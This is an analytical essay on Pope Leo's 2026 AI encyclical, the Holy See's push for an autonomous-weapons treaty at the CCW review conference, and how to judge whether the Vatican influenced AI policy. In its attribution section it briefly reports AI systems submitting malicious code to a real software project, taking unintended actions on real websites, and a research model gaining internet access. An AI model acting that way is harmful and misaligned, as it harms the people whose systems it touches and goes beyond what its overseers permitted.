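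The Vatican was among the first states to call for a ban on the weapons, in 2014. In August 2024, its representative in Geneva asked for a binding legal instrument and for an immediate moratorium on developing and using the weapons until states agreed on that instrument, according to Di Bussolo (2024) in *La Santa Sede*. The Holy See repeated the request for a moratorium in February 2026, three months before the encyclical, according to Crux's *Holy See renews call for moratorium on AI weapons-development* (2026).

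The Holy See then submitted a paper to the Seventh Review Conference of the CCW. The paper, as described in RIIAL's *Santa Sede*, an article on the website of a Latin American Church network, was considerably more detailed than a papal speech. The Holy See wanted a clear prohibition on systems that select human beings as targets, and it tried to specify what human control would require. The people in charge must have a real opportunity to question a machine's recommendation and refuse to use force. If operations move too fast for that, they supervise in name only. Designers and commanders should keep logs so that nobody can shift responsibility to the machine.

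The paper's legal argument gives moral opinion a formal role. Under the Martens clause, a provision in the laws of war, the "dictates of public conscience" still protect people where no treaty covers a case. The Holy See argued that conduct may violate public conscience even if no rule expressly forbids it, so a weapon that could follow every existing rule might still be unacceptable. Governments that consider existing law sufficient disagree. If they accepted the argument, a widely shared moral judgement would be a reason to write new law, and religious leaders could help show that people share it.

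But the paper came late in the conference. In *Vatican To UN Weapons Conference*, Payne dates it to 19 November, the fourth of five days. By that evening, delegates had already put the operative parts of the main proposal in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark wording they haven't agreed on.

### What the conference decided

The conference ended early on Saturday, 21 November, without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The parties agreed to "elaborate" an instrument over the next two years. A group of government experts will work on it and recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

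Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations. The CCW has 128 parties, any of which can block a decision, as Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) explains. The most detailed account of what happened to the proposal comes from Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, so his judgements are partisan, but the changes he lists are specific:

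- Early in the week, a clear majority backed negotiations on a legally binding protocol by 2028.
- By Thursday evening, some delegations wanted to "consider and formulate" rules instead of negotiating them.
- On Friday afternoon, a new draft mentioned a "framework protocol", a term that hardly anyone seemed to understand.
- During the night, this became an instrument with both binding and non-binding parts.
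- At about 2:00 on Saturday, the draft still had states negotiating an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions".
- By 3:30, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone.

Russia reportedly said that it had no instructions to agree to any negotiations. The United States' share of the blame is less clear. Løvold describes the two countries as weakening the text together, but Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, which retells a story from The Guardian, quotes diplomats who accused Russia of acting in bad faith and said the Americans had looked for a compromise. The US was still unwilling to accept a binding treaty. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* also lists Israel among the opponents.

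The result is slightly better than the same forum's in 2023. Russia also blocked the procedure for more than a day that year, and the parties agreed only to consider possible elements of an instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls*. They have now agreed to produce the instrument itself. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC (2026) regretted that states had not agreed on a clear mandate to negotiate one.

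Tegmark said scathingly that states had agreed it was enough "to just talk about the issue, for the 14th year". Three weeks earlier, he had said that the Vatican could help steer AI. Most governments already agreed with the Vatican on the issue the states were discussing, but they still couldn't get a treaty past the consensus rule, which Tegmark also criticised.

### Why a majority was not enough

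Support for a treaty shrinks as the commitment gets firmer. Human Rights Watch's *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War* (2026) and Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign Human Rights Watch co-founded, both counted supporters before the conference.

| What states supported | Number of states | Source |
|---|---|---|
| A UN committee's call to negotiate an instrument, October 2026 | 163 | A News |
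| A legally binding instrument in principle, by May 2026 | 130 | Human Rights Watch |
| Binding rules within a fairly short time, November 2026 | About 100 | Khaama Press |
| Negotiations based on the existing draft text, by August 2026 | Over 70 | Stop Killer Robots |

Of the states ready to negotiate from the existing draft, 66 were parties to the CCW, or 52% of its 128 parties. That would be a simple majority, but short of the two-thirds needed to settle disputes in Oslo in 1997.

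The Holy See is also a party, so in theory it had the same veto as Russia. But a veto only helps a party that prefers the present situation to the proposal. Blocking the weak text would have left no mandate at all, which would have suited Russia at least as well. Moral pressure has the same difficulty, since a government that doesn't mind criticism can wait until the others lower their demands.

The alternative is to leave the forum, as supporters of the landmine and cluster munition bans did. Løvold thinks states serious about the subject must now do this. The Vatican could join a core group again, as it did on cluster munitions. A treaty without Russia and the United States would leave out two of the most important armies, but it would bind many others and might shame the absentees a little. People could also judge the Vatican on its organising work, which has effects that are easier to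 see than those of a speech.

The CCW offers one encouraging precedent. In 1995 its parties banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, before such weapons came into wide use, and the ICRC cites this as proof that early action works. Early action is also possible on superintelligence, because it doesn't exist yet and no army depends on it. But states would be giving up much more than they did with lasers. They accepted the laser ban partly because they had other ways to win battles, whereas many of them expect advanced AI to decide who wins.

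### Who cites the encyclical

Since May 2026, the clearest citations of *Magnifica humanitas* have come from people who already wanted what Leo was asking for. Human Rights Watch, which had campaigned against autonomous weapons since 2013, used it the day after its release to argue that undecided governments should take the Vatican's view into account and act. An encyclical gives such a campaign a new argument and perhaps access to ministries in Catholic countries.

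The Nobel laureates' meeting at Castel Gandolfo in July also drew on the encyclical. Adibuah (2026) reports in *Vatican hosts 200+ Nobel laureates, scholars for global AI security summit* that its organiser, Alessio Pecorario, called it a response to Leo's call for disarmament. The encyclical had a real effect in shaping the agenda of an event that people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic attended, but attendance doesn't commit a company to anything. According to the Salesian Bulletin, the resulting declaration was meant "to define principles and guidelines", so it belongs in the same category as the Rome Call.

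No legislature, regulator or leading AI company seems to have publicly named the encyclical as the reason for a new rule. Six months is little time for that, since most legislation takes years. Politicians may also have good reasons not to mention a pope. An American senator who wants votes from Baptists and atheists would probably rather talk about children and jobs, even if the encyclical had persuaded her.

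Open rejection is also rare, though some powerful people have shown their disagreement in other ways. In November 2025, before the encyclical, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen posted and later deleted a meme mocking one of Leo's posts about moral discernment in AI. The American government's disagreement matters more. In January 2026, according to Crux, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the armed forces to "more fully incorporate AI and Autonomy" into planning and experiments. Hegseth wasn't responding to Leo, but his policy is close to the opposite of a moratorium.

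In February 2026, three months before the encyclical, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude in fully autonomous weapons, which Leo also opposes. The government threatened the company with serious commercial consequences. Amodei mainly argued that current AI is not reliable enough for such weapons, whereas the Holy See thinks a machine should not make these decisions however reliable it is. A company can therefore do what the pope wants for its own reasons, and those reasons might no longer apply if models become more reliable.

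### The problem of attribution

The order of events in 2026 makes Leo look influential. In May he asked for a slower pace of AI development. In July AI company employees published *Pacing the Frontier*, a petition on slowing AI down. In September Amodei called for a slowdown, and Altman, Hassabis and Musk backed him. In November Amodei described a possible law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wanted mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. At the end of that month, Altman and Brockman proposed limiting how far AI may exceed human ability.

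Some of this resembles what Leo wanted, especially the independent oversight. But nobody can observe what would have happened without his encyclical, so its effect can't be measured directly. There are at least three other explanations for the resemblance.

The most obvious alternative explanation is that AI itself changed. The models became much more capable in 2026, and some of them behaved badly. In October the UK AI Security Institute described a test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project. Anthropic reported that month that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites, and OpenAI had paused its most advanced training in September after a research model gained limited internet access. An executive who read about these incidents, or had to deal with one, would have had reason to suggest slowing down without the pope's appeal.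 The same progress probably also explains why Leo chose AI as the subject of his first encyclical, so the encyclical and executives' calls to slow down could have a shared cause without one having led to the other.

AI researchers and advocates may also have influenced the Vatican. Anthropic's Chris Olah spoke at the encyclical's launch, and FLI had been making requests to the Vatican since at least 2024. People who already wanted restraint sought out a respected ally, so their later support for restraint isn't evidence that the pope persuaded them. Amodei and Altman had signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk two years before Leo became pope.

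Finally, other people made the same appeal at around the same time. In August 2026 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line" on autonomous weapons. If a government had changed its position in Geneva, it would have been hard to say whether Leo, Guterres or Spoljaric had persuaded it. The three appeals might also have worked only in combination, in which case it would make little sense to divide the credit.

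Votes at the UN suggest that the Vatican's separate effect was small. In the General Assembly's disarmament committee, a first resolution on autonomous weapons won 164 votes in November 2023, and another won 163 in October 2026. The second called for negotiations, whereas the first mainly asked for a report, so almost the same number of states accepted a stronger demand. But this shift was under way before the encyclical and reflects years of work by diplomats and campaigners.

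The encyclical may still have had an effect. It could have made an executive more willing to say in public what he already thought, or made it easier for a minister in a Catholic country to support a treaty. Small effects like these add up, but they leave little evidence.

### What would show that the Vatican made a difference

The Beagle Channel dispute provides good evidence that a pope can influence a treaty. In December 1978 Argentina and Chile were on the verge of war over three small islands at the southern tip of South America. John Paul II sent Cardinal Antonio Samorè to both capitals, the two governments asked the pope to mediate, and in 1984 they signed a treaty at the Vatican. The evidence is good because both sides requested his help, his envoy proposed terms and both governments acknowledged what he had done. But both countries were mostly Catholic and wanted a way out. The United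 States and China aren't mostly Catholic, so a similar role in the AI race would be much harder to arrange.

For AI, the best evidence that a moral appeal worked would be a change in a government's or company's position. Suppose a state that had opposed a treaty on autonomous weapons came to support one, and its internal papers from the time showed ministers discussing the pope's appeal. This would be far more convincing than praise from a state that had always been in favour, or a politician's speech years later giving a popular pope some of the credit. Internal emails, which sometimes come out in lawsuits, could provide similar evidence about a company.

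Distinctive wording would also help trace the Vatican's influence. The encyclical requires "effective, self-aware and responsible human control" over lethal force, and the Holy See repeated the phrase in its paper for Geneva. Others rarely describe such control as "self-aware", so if the term appeared in a treaty or a bill, someone involved in the drafting had probably read the Vatican's text. This would show influence on the drafting, though legislators might have passed a similar rule with different wording anyway.

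Researchers could also compare mostly Catholic states with others. Suppose 20 mostly Catholic states and 40 others were undecided about a treaty in May 2026, and eight from each group support it by 2028. That is 40% of the Catholic group and 20% of the rest. If the Catholic states would otherwise have changed at the same rate as the others, four would have supported the treaty anyway, and the other four could be attributed to the Vatican's influence. Past votes would show whether the two groups had been changing at the same rate before the encyclical. Researchers would also have to allow for alliances, since NATO membership explains so much of how states have responded to the nuclear ban.

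There are too few companies for this kind of comparison, so it is better to look at how much a company gives up. A press release that quotes the pope requires little sacrifice. Stronger evidence would be a company delaying a profitable model, accepting outside inspectors or giving up a military contract, with people inside it saying the Vatican had tipped the decision. That evidence would be especially strong if competitors facing the same incidents and regulators did nothing.
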